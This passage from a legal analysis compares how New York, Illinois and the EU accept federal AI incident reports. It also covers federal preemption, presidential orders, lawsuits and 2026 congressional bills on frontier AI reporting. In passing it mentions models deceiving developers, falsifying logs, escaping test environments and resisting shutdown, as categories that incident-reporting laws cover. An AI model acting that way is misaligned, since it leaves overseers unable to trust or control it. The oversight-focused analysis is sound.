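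## How New York, Illinois and the EU treat reports made under other rules

New York copied most of California's substitution clause but added that a developer relying on a designated federal rule must send the DFS office a copy of each report the rule requires, at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. Cal OES could get that condition only by negotiating with a federal agency. Illinois requires much more of a federal rule before accepting it, but offers developers more in return. The EU makes some allowance for reports under its own laws, but not for reports to American authorities.

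### New York's copy rule

New York's clause is in subdivisions 8 to 10 of section 1422 of the General Business Law, according to the New York State Senate's text. Designation, declaration and revocation work as they do in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also calls the clause similar to California's, apart from the copies.

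Suppose the office designates a federal rule with an 80-hour deadline because it considers eight extra hours insubstantial. A developer that has opted in can then report at hour 79. New York has given up its own 72-hour deadline but still gets its copy at hour 79, while California might get no report.

The developer saves the work of writing a second report, though it still has to send one.

The duty to send New York copies covers any incident reports "required by such federal standards". If the federal rule requires a follow-up report after 30 days, the developer must send New York that report too, even though amended reports are optional under the state's own act. If the federal rule makes follow-ups optional, the developer apparently doesn't have to copy them to the state.

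A developer that reports to the federal agency on time but forgets to send New York a copy has probably still met the state's reporting deadline, because the duty to send the copy is in a separate paragraph from the one that treats the developer as compliant. Forgetting the copy is a separate violation, however, and a large developer could probably be fined for it, since the act's penalties cover failing to "transmit a compliant document".

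The act makes no exception for federal secrecy. If a federal agency classified the incident reports it received or barred developers from sharing them, a developer could not lawfully send New York copies. It would have to withdraw its declaration and write the state a separate report without the secret details.

New York also compares the federal rule with its own law more narrowly than California does. The office must check the rule against subdivision 3, which contains the 72-hour duty and the 24-hour warning. The list of what a report must contain is in subdivision 1, so a federal form that doesn't ask about internal use could easily pass, and New York would then receive a copy without that information. Large developers would still have to send the state their regular summaries of risks from internal use, because that duty is in subdivision 2 and this clause doesn't let a federal rule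 replace it.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's office may already pass reports to other governmental entities. If a developer had opted in to a federal rule in both states, Cal OES could eventually get New York's copy of a report that the developer no longer had to send to Cal OES.

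### Illinois's designation clause

Section 17 of the Illinois act, in the Illinois General Assembly text, requires the state's emergency management agency to consult the Attorney General and designate qualifying federal documents on its website. A document must meet all of these conditions:

- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the act's.
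- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act".
- It requires large developers to undergo independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the act's.

The section's fourth condition only confirms that the document need not require reports to Illinois. Unlike New York, Illinois does not require copies of these reports, so it might not receive them at all.

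Law firms have mostly described the clause accurately. Morrison Foerster writes that a federal regime must impose matching requirements for incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits. This slightly overstates the condition on risk, which requires only that the document be "intended" to assess, detect or mitigate it. Wilson Sonsini (2026) refers instead to matching obligations on risk assessment. Both firms are right that a federal rule without audit requirements does not qualify.

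**Partial designation.** A federal rule that covers only incident reports can't qualify, even for the reporting part of the Illinois act, because the agency can designate a document only if it meets every condition. The words "to the extent" appear later, in the paragraph on what happens after a developer opts in, and don't relax the conditions.

It is less clear whether the agency could combine a federal reporting rule with a separate federal audit rule. The act allows it to designate "one or more" documents, but each condition refers to "the law, regulation, or guidance document", which suggests that a single document must meet all the conditions. Illinois's general rules of interpretation allow singular words to cover several things, so combining documents is at least arguable. Allowing this would also be sensible, because Illinois would lose nothing if the federal government split the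 same requirements between two documents.

To count in place of Illinois's incident reporting duty, a federal rule must require audits of incident reporting, which Illinois itself doesn't directly require. Illinois's audits check compliance with section 10, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, but the duty to report incidents is in section 15. If Congress copied Illinois's audit provision word for word, an opponent could argue that the federal law failed Illinois's test. The agency could answer that a safety framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an audit of the framework checks much of what an audit of incident reporting would.

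The audit condition seems to apply from January 1, 2027, although Illinois's own audits start a year later. A federal rule whose audits also started in 2028 should be close enough to count, but a rule that never required audits would not.

**The duty to designate.** California and New York "may" designate a federal rule, but Illinois "shall". The sensible reading of "shall" is that the Illinois agency must act once a qualifying document exists, since a literal reading would require it to designate a document even if none qualified. A developer could then ask a court to order a designation in Illinois, though the same request would be very weak in the other two states. The agency would still have broad discretion to find that a document was not substantially equivalent, and the act sets no deadline for designation.

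In New York, a developer that follows a federal rule satisfies only subdivision 3. In Illinois, the developer is "deemed in compliance with this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Wilson Sonsini calls the Illinois mechanism broader than the other two. That is true of its potential benefits, but the mechanism is also much harder to use.

Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering only the act's "corresponding requirements." This is better than the literal reading, under which the clause might also excuse a developer from Illinois's registration fee or whistleblower rules, even if the federal document covered neither. On the literal reading, the phrase "to the extent" would add little, and it would be strange if employees in Illinois lost their protection against retaliation because their employer had filed incident reports with a federal agency.

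**How the arrangement ends.** In California and New York, a developer's protection ends if the state revokes the designation. Illinois's act requires the agency only to "issue updated guidance documents on its website" when the conditions are no longer met, and it mentions no way for the protection to end except the developer's own withdrawal. A developer might therefore argue that it stays protected if it keeps following a weakened federal rule after the agency has removed the rule from its website. That argument is weak because the protection depends on following a "designated" document, but the agency could prevent the dispute by writing an end date into its declaration process.

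### Three invented federal rules

To see how the clauses differ in practice, imagine three federal rules. Each covers the states' four categories of incident, includes the 24-hour warning, binds all frontier developers and is meant to manage catastrophic risk. They differ as follows:

- **The 15-day rule** requires a report within 15 days of discovering an incident.
- **The 72-hour rule** requires one within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief.
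- **The audit rule** has the same 72-hour deadline and also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-day rule | Qualifies | Almost certainly fails, because it is too slow | Fails, because it is too slow and has no audits |
| 72-hour rule | Qualifies | Qualifies | Fails, because it has no audits |
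| Audit rule | Qualifies | Qualifies | **Agency's judgment:** depends on how closely the audits and the approach to risk match the act |
| If a rule qualifies, must the state designate it? | No. **Agency's judgment** | No. **Agency's judgment** | Yes, on the better reading |

New York's office could hardly call the 15-day rule substantially equivalent, because it allows five times as long as New York's own deadline and its clock starts later. Only the audit rule has a chance of being accepted in all three states. Latham & Watkins similarly expects, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), that a federal framework would need audits, incident reporting and risk assessment to satisfy Illinois.

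The savings are uneven. Without any designation, a developer bound by one of these federal rules would make five submissions in the United States for each incident: one to the federal agency, one each to California and New York, and two in Illinois. If every state designated whatever qualified and the developer opted in everywhere it could, the totals would be:

| Federal rule | Submissions | Recipients |
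|---|---|---|
| 15-day rule | 4 | Federal agency, New York, two Illinois offices |
| 72-hour rule | 4 | Federal agency, New York (a copy), two Illinois offices |
| Audit rule | 2 | Federal agency, New York (a copy) |

These totals exclude the 24-hour warning and any reports the developer must make to the EU. The 15-day rule helps a company least, because the company would still have to write a report within 72 hours for New York and Illinois.

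The results could change if the federal rule were drafted so that its 72 hours started only when a company formally determined that an incident had occurred. California could still accept the rule easily. New York's office would have to decide how much the missing reasonable-belief trigger mattered, given that legislators had negotiated for it. In the March 2027 example, staff had the facts on Tuesday at 17:00 and the committee made its determination on Thursday at noon, so the federal deadline would fall 43 hours later than if the clock had started when staff had the facts. The office should probably refuse such a rule, since a company could extend the delay by holding its committee meeting later.

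The audit rule also creates a risk for developers in California and New York. Both states treat failing to meet the designated federal document as a violation of their own law, and neither limits this to the document's reporting provisions. A developer that opted in and then skipped its federal audit could therefore violate both state laws, even though they don't require audits. The states could not easily fine it for that, but a cautious company might prefer to keep filing the short state forms.

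### Reports filed in another state

No state accepts a report filed in another. All three substitution clauses cover only federal laws, regulations and guidance, so the DFS office and its counterparts cannot designate another state's law. New York could therefore accept compliance with voluntary federal guidance, but not a report a developer had already sent to Illinois about the same incident, under the same definition and within the same 72 hours.

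Section 1424 of New York's act adds that its duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law", so they don't relieve anyone of those other duties. For example, if hackers steal model weights along with customers' personal data, a report to the DFS office doesn't replace the notices that data-breach laws require. Section 30 of the Illinois act is nearly identical.

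New York's federal option still applies despite the cumulative clause, because that clause concerns duties under other laws, while subdivision 9 provides a second way to meet New York's own duty. Even if the two conflicted, courts usually give effect to the more specific provision.

New York could still reduce the paperwork by letting developers upload their Illinois report instead of filling in a separate form, because its office has the power to write any rules it needs to implement the act. Developers would still have to file in New York by New York's deadline.

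### Reports under other EU rules

Article 73 of the AI Act, the separate incident duty for high-risk systems, contains the EU's nearest equivalent to the state clauses. It requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only serious incidents that breach obligations protecting fundamental rights. A similar provision covers medical devices. For example, if an AI diagnostic device injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury under the EU's medical device rules. It reports under the AI Act if the device systematically gives worse results for one ethnic group, in breach of equality law.

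The EU rule applies automatically, so no agency has to designate the other law and the company doesn't have to declare anything. But except for medical devices, the AI Act doesn't list which laws are equivalent, so the company bears the risk of guessing wrong. For instance, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system may already have to report major technology failures under EU financial rules, and would have to judge whether that duty is equivalent. The question is not urgent while the high-risk rules are postponed.

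None of this helps the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 55 has no matching exception, even for reports under other EU laws.

**Reports to American authorities.** Neither Article 55 nor the Code of Practice lets a developer substitute a report to an American authority, and Article 73's exception is limited to EU legislation. A developer can reuse the text of a state report, but it must still send the AI Office a separate report with everything the Code requires. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where a suitable confidentiality arrangement exists. Such exchanges would let governments compare reports, but a company would still have to file with the AI Office.

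In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for reporting incidents under several EU laws. A company would enter its information once, and the portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, would send it to the right authorities. The proposal covers incidents under the EU's main laws on cybersecurity, data protection, financial technology, digital identity and critical infrastructure, but not serious incidents under the AI Act.

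An AI developer could therefore use the portal only to report an incident's side effects. If someone stole model weights and personal data in the same attack, the developer could notify data protection authorities through the portal but would report to the AI Office separately.

The portal is in a bill that appears to be still under negotiation, separate from the AI amendments that became law in July 2026. The Commission's proposal gives companies 18 months after the law enters into force before they have to use the portal, so it could not be in general use by March 2027, when the invented incident takes place. Parliament and the Council could add AI incidents to the portal before they adopt the bill, but that would change where companies file and not necessarily what they must report or when.

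### Rules and forms in New York and Illinois

New York has begun setting up its system, but neither it nor Illinois appears to have proposed a federal substitute for its own reporting rules. In September, Governor Hochul announced the DFS office's first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reported the same day that the state planned, starting in November, to direct large developers to register.

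The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and it opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, providing details such as their owners and contacts. Registration is separate from incident reporting, which DIGIT will also oversee. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reports that the unit is still hiring.

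DIGIT does not appear to have published a proposed regulation on incident reports or federal substitutes. New York agencies normally have to take public comments for at least 60 days before adopting a rule, so a designation proposed in December could not be adopted by January 1 unless DIGIT used its emergency powers. This matters little while there is no federal rule to designate. The lack of rules on the 72-hour deadline is a bigger problem, because companies will have to comply before DIGIT has explained when the 72 hours start.

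DIGIT has more freedom to act than Cal OES because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, California's act gives its agency no general rulemaking power. If DIGIT used its general powers to require a detailed report after each incident, that duty might fall outside subdivision 3. A developer that had opted in to a federal rule could then still have to file that report with New York, which would make the state's federal option less useful.

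A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Adding audits alone wouldn't make New York's test for federal rules as demanding as Illinois's, because subdivision 8 compares only incident reporting. If legislators also amended that subdivision to match Illinois's test, the hypothetical 72-hour rule would qualify only in California.

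Illinois's agency does not appear to have published an incident form, a list of designated federal rules or a process for developers to declare that they are relying on one. It can apparently post designations on its website without the formal rulemaking that California and New York require, so it could respond to a new federal rule faster than either state. The incident form is more urgent because developers must start reporting on January 1, and the act doesn't suspend their 72-hour deadline if the form isn't ready. A developer with an incident to report that week should write to both Illinois offices directly and keep proof of when it did.

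## Presidential orders and lawsuits against state AI laws

The state deadlines would also stop applying if federal law displaced them. President Trump has been trying to make that happen since December 2025, so far with no effect on incident reporting. When Illinois passed its law in July 2026, neither California's nor New York's had faced a federal challenge. That still appears to be true in December 2026, and nobody appears to have sued over the Illinois law either.

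### Why a presidential order cannot cancel a state deadline

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and the laws Congress makes, and courts extend it to regulations that an agency issues using power Congress gave it. Preemption takes three forms:

- Express preemption: Congress writes that states may not regulate a subject. One sentence forbidding states to require AI incident reports would end all three duties.
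- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. Nuclear safety is the usual example.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

Each form of preemption needs a federal law. A presidential order is an instruction to the executive branch, and it binds states only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president power to make rules for them on that subject. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside a state procedural rule.

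Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Law Blocked* reports that a federal judge recently held that New York could not enforce its climate compensation law, in a ruling that relied on the Clean Air Act. Congress has passed no comparable statute on AI incidents that challengers to state AI laws could rely on.

An order can still tell agencies to write rules or sue, and can put financial pressure on states. Trump's order of December 11, 2025 does all of this. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and commits the administration to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until one exists. The only state law it mentions is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although SB 53 had already been enacted. The governors of New York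 and Illinois had not yet signed their states' bills.

### What the December 2025 order has produced

| Agency | Instruction | Result by December 2026 | Names SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Created on January 9; joined a suit against Colorado | No known suit against any of them |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of onerous state laws by March 11 | Apparently unpublished | No list to name them |
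| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | No such condition apparently in force | No |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting standard that preempts conflicting state laws | Apparently not started | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer protection law preempts state AI laws | Draft published on July 7 | Uses Colorado's law as its example |

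The task force's one known success came in Colorado. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, Elon Musk's xAI sued the state on April 9 and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement that same day, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Legislators then rewrote the law. This is weak evidence about how a court would treat a reporting deadline, since Colorado had already agreed to pause enforcement and its law covered a quite different subject.

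The foundation also points out that the department relied on a private plaintiff in Colorado and would find it harder to sue alone. Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious plaintiffs against SB 53, but neither seems eager to sue, since Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI now wants California to toughen it. xAI, which has already sued one state, is a more plausible plaintiff.

The order gave the task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. An October 13 memo from Attorney General Todd Blanche folds it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which will also lead the department's work on AI crime, as Stanciuc reported in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (2026). The new task force can still sue states, but its staff must now divide their time between those lawsuits and prosecutions.

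**The Commerce list.** The order requires the list to include any law that compels developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the Constitution, so the incident reporting laws are obvious candidates. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce on February 19 to include the RAISE Act and Colorado's law, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. In their letter, which Evans's office posted, they complain of "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent" state rules. They wrote it five weeks before Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act.

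Commerce had still not published the list on June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, and does not appear to have done so since. Even if the list named all three laws, they would stay in force, because it only guides lawsuits and funding decisions.

States on the list would lose access to the money in a federal broadband program that isn't needed for building networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that about $20 billion was on hold at the end of June, when the official in charge promised new guidance "this summer". No guidance tying the money to any of the three laws appears to have followed.

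The order also directs agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money. That could matter more to a developer than the broadband funds. If New York made such a promise, the 72-hour reporting duty would remain law, but a developer that missed the deadline would face little risk while the promise lasted.

The instruction to the FCC is the most direct threat to the state deadlines, because it concerns a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models. The FCC has 90 days to begin, but that period starts only when Commerce identifies the onerous state laws. Commerce is late, which has delayed the FCC. The FCC would also have to show that Congress gave it power over the subject. Its powers cover communications by wire and radio, and it's hard to see how a report about a model deceiving its developer fits.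 If the FCC adopted a standard that survived in court, the standard might preempt the state duties or be considered for designation under the state laws' substitution clauses, depending on what it required.

The FTC's draft policy statement came nearly four months late and doesn't appear to be final. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), it deals with companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed goals. The FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The dispute has little bearing on incident reporting, because a developer can report an incident to New York without changing its model's outputs.

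The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House published one in March. The Washington Legal Foundation thinks only Congress could broadly preempt state AI laws.

### The interstate commerce argument

The December order says that state AI laws sometimes regulate beyond state borders. A challenger would make this argument under the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. The rule stops states from favoring local businesses or placing excessive burdens on trade between states.

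The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever farmers raised them, and nearly all the cost fell on farms in other states. The Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it has effects in other states. It also rejected the producers' claim that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits, although six justices agreed that courts could still weigh burdens against benefits in other cases.

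A reporting deadline looks easier to defend than the pork law. All three acts treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and filling in a one-page form costs far less than rebuilding barns. The states would also argue that fast reports help them protect their own residents.

A challenge to SB 53 would be strongest if it involved an incident with almost no connection to California. Suppose a Texas company's unreleased model injures someone in Texas. As written, SB 53 would require the company to report the incident to Cal OES. Even if a court refused to apply the law to that incident, companies that operate in California would still have a duty to report.

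The other complaint is that state laws form a patchwork. Conflicting state rules can be unconstitutional. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. Reporting deadlines don't conflict in that way, because a developer that sends all its state reports 70 hours after it first has the facts is on time in all three states.

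### Compelled speech in a confidential report

The First Amendment limits a government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to write that its own product is dangerous.

Keeping the reports from the public helps the states' defense less than it might seem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that a state requirement for online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content probably violated the First Amendment. The court reached this conclusion even though the assessments went to the Attorney General on request and stayed confidential.

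The better reply is that an incident report mostly states facts about the company's own product. Governments have long required similar reports about workplace injuries, drug side effects and aircraft accidents. The California children's law, by contrast, made companies give opinions about which content was harmful. If every compelled report to a regulator were unconstitutional, many ordinary safety laws would be invalid along with SB 53.

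But one of the four required items involves judgment. A developer must explain why the incident qualifies, and for deception that means explaining why catastrophic risk has materially increased, which honest engineers could disagree about. A court might strike down this item and keep the other three, which would still give the state a warning. Confidentiality helps the states' case because the law does not force the company to criticize its product in public.

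This is probably the strongest constitutional argument against the deadlines, though a challenge to the whole duty would still be more likely to fail than succeed. A ruling against California would bind federal courts in New York and Illinois only if it came from the Supreme Court.

### Conflict with federal policy

In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the Supremacy Clause protects federal laws, not the preferences of federal officials. It rejected the argument that state prosecutions were preempted because they might upset federal enforcement priorities. The administration would face the same problem if it argued that state reporting duties obstruct its policy of minimal regulation, because that policy isn't a law.

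One precedent unfavorable to the states involves a California reporting law. The law required insurers to disclose details of policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's foreign policy, even though no statute expressly forbade it.

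The administration might invoke *Garamendi* by presenting AI as a foreign policy matter. The December order describes a "race with adversaries". The states could reply that *Garamendi* rested on agreements the president had made with foreign governments to settle the same kind of insurance claims, and that *Medellín* later described this line of cases as narrow. No known agreement with another country covers what AI developers tell American states. Applying *Garamendi* to a general wish to beat China would greatly extend the precedent.

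### The June 2026 framework for early access

Trump's June 2026 order, which called for the voluntary framework for early access to models, disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October analysis. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the White House "doubled down" on voluntary self-policing in September. In October the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

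Early access comes before release, but an incident can happen a year later or involve a model the company never releases. A framework tied to release dates might never have covered the internal version in the March 2027 example if the invented company had no plans to release it, yet the deception was reportable in all three states.

A company can easily do both, so the framework does not make compliance with state law impossible. A challenger would have to argue that the federal government chose a voluntary system and that compulsory state reports undermine that choice. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) is a problem for that argument. The Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards on boats. The Supreme Court held that this decision did not prevent states from requiring them, so an injured family could still sue a manufacturer under state law for leaving them off.

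The facts also weaken the federal case against state laws. The framework's details were still secret in early November, and a court would have difficulty finding that a state law obstructs a plan it hasn't seen. Federal officials also want incident information themselves. Lau and colleagues report that in October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents.

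Compulsory federal measures could conflict with state law. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. Export controls rest on acts of Congress, so they can preempt state law, which a voluntary framework can't do. If Commerce lawfully forbade a developer to disclose certain technical details and New York required them, the federal prohibition would prevail, but the developer would still have to give New York the rest of the report.

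### Deadlines while a lawsuit is pending

A developer has to keep meeting a state law's deadlines while a lawsuit challenges that law, unless a court blocks enforcement or the state agrees to pause it, as Colorado did.

If the Justice Department sued New York on Wednesday, March 3, 2027, in the middle of the invented incident, the company's report on the deception would still be due at 17:00 on Friday. Its Illinois report would be due at the same time, whatever happened in New York. A developer that thinks the law is invalid can file on time and note in the report that it does not concede the law's validity. It can also sue before any incident and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case continues.

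An injunction may protect only the company that won it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot grant broader relief than the plaintiffs need. If xAI won an injunction against SB 53, Google would probably still have to report. A suit by the federal government might produce a broader order, since the government could argue that it needs the state to stop enforcing the law entirely.

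Relying on an attorney general's promise not to enforce a law is riskier than relying on an injunction, because the law remains in effect and a successor may decide to enforce it. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to reassess their exposure in states that elected new attorneys general in November. An injunction also carries some risk. If a higher court reverses it, the state might seek fines for reports the company skipped in the meantime, and the law on whether it can do so is unsettled. The cautious course is to write the report by the usual deadline and either keep it or file it.

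WilmerHale also advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with their duties under state and local law. A developer that joins the federal framework should therefore avoid confidentiality promises that would stop it from reporting an incident to Illinois.

If the reporting deadlines were blocked, states could still demand the same information in other ways, including subpoenas for the records behind a company's one-page form. In November, California sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and withholding the full range of incidents it knew about, according to Johnson's *California sues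 OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Johnson's account does not mention SB 53, so the case may never test that law.

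## Bills in Congress and the argument for one national reporting rule

In 2025 the House passed a ban on enforcing state AI laws that was broad enough to cover incident reporting. The leading House proposal of mid-2026 would have replaced the state deadlines with a federal one. But the three main frontier AI bills as of December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in place.

### The 2025 moratorium

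In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have covered state laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems. Some senators tried to keep the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but the compromise failed, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

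The moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating a federal reporting duty to replace them. SB 53 was still a bill at the time, so under the House version California could have enacted its reporting deadline but not enforced it until 2035. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill that December without it.

### The Great American AI Act

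On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from passing, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. It exempted laws of general application and laws about what happens after deployment, such as how companies distribute or use a model.

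The Future of Privacy Forum expects that the bar would have affected SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. But incident reporting can concern either a model's development or its use. California could argue that its duty to report an injury caused by a released model concerned use, while a duty to report that a model had deceived its developer during training would clearly concern development. A court might have kept the state deadlines for the injury and ended them for the deception, which would have made compliance harder.

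The draft would have required developers to report an incident to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell a law enforcement agency about an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* lists the events that would trigger a report: interference with a model's weights, a failure of its risk-mitigation measures, or loss of control.

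None of those events has to injure anyone, so the federal duty would have covered thefts of weights that the states don't require developers to report. But it left out the states' deception category. If a model falsified its logs, that might still count as a failure of risk mitigation, though a developer could dispute this. A slower federal deadline would also have replaced the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

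The draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state reporting duties have no revenue threshold. A start-up that trained a frontier model before it had many customers could therefore have had no duty to report under either federal or state law.

After three years, the state laws would probably have become enforceable again, since preemption doesn't repeal a law. Companies would have had to learn the federal system and then, unless Congress extended the preemption, return to the state ones.

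The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. ArcaMax quoted Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI as saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful overall as written because of its preemption.

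The White House had a different objection. It was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 essay from the Canary Institute. It also removed the revenue threshold for incident reports.

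The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follow the states' four categories but drop the condition that weight theft or loss of control must cause injury. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", which the Canary essay reads as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, the July escape of OpenAI's models, which California said fell outside SB 53, would have required a federal report.

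Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them and to sue developers that broke the rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. But the essay points out that the bill gave the federal office no funding and no power to demand documents.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting. It is unclear whether the clause would also displace the three existing state laws. The word "new" suggests that they would survive, and the Foundation for American Innovation describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws. But Trahan's summary names all three existing laws as examples of what the clause targets, and the Canary essay assumes it would displace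 them. The June draft avoided this ambiguity by barring states from keeping existing laws in effect.

If section 9 blocked only duties created later, developers would still have to meet the three state deadlines and a federal one. New York's DFS office might be unable to add reporting requirements by regulation, because those would be new.

The essay also warns that the bill did not make preemption depend on the federal duties being in force. If a court struck down those duties as compelled speech, for example, the bar on state law could remain in effect. A sentence ending preemption whenever the federal duties were not in force would fix this.

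### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a different approach in June. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a developer to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. Commerce would have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing danger, and the developer would have to send updates as it learned more.

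Moran's list of events is much longer than the states'. It includes attempts to resist shutdown, credible attempts to steal weights, and some near misses that would have been serious but for luck. It also covers dangerous capabilities that have not harmed anyone. For example, if an evaluation showed that a model could materially help someone build a biological weapon, the developer might have to report it, although no state law or EU rule requires an incident report for that alone.

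The bill has no clause overriding state reporting laws, but it limits how states could use the federal reports. Governments could not use information from the reports to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the federal duty or respond to a danger. They could still act on evidence they obtained independently.

These limits would make companies more willing to explain their mistakes. In the March 2027 example, the company could explain the root cause more frankly in its federal report than in its EU report, which Illinois might still use against it.

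But the same limits would make the bill awkward as a substitute under California's law. If Cal OES designated the bill and a developer that had opted in reported late, the state's Attorney General might not be able to use the federal report as evidence. New York could have the same problem with its copy. New York and Illinois may also consider seven days too slow to be equivalent to 72 hours.

### The bills under discussion in December 2026

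Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
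- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

None of these bills would override stronger state laws. That is a reversal for Trahan from June and July. Her office released a summary of the new version on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

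| Proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline | Effect on state reporting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
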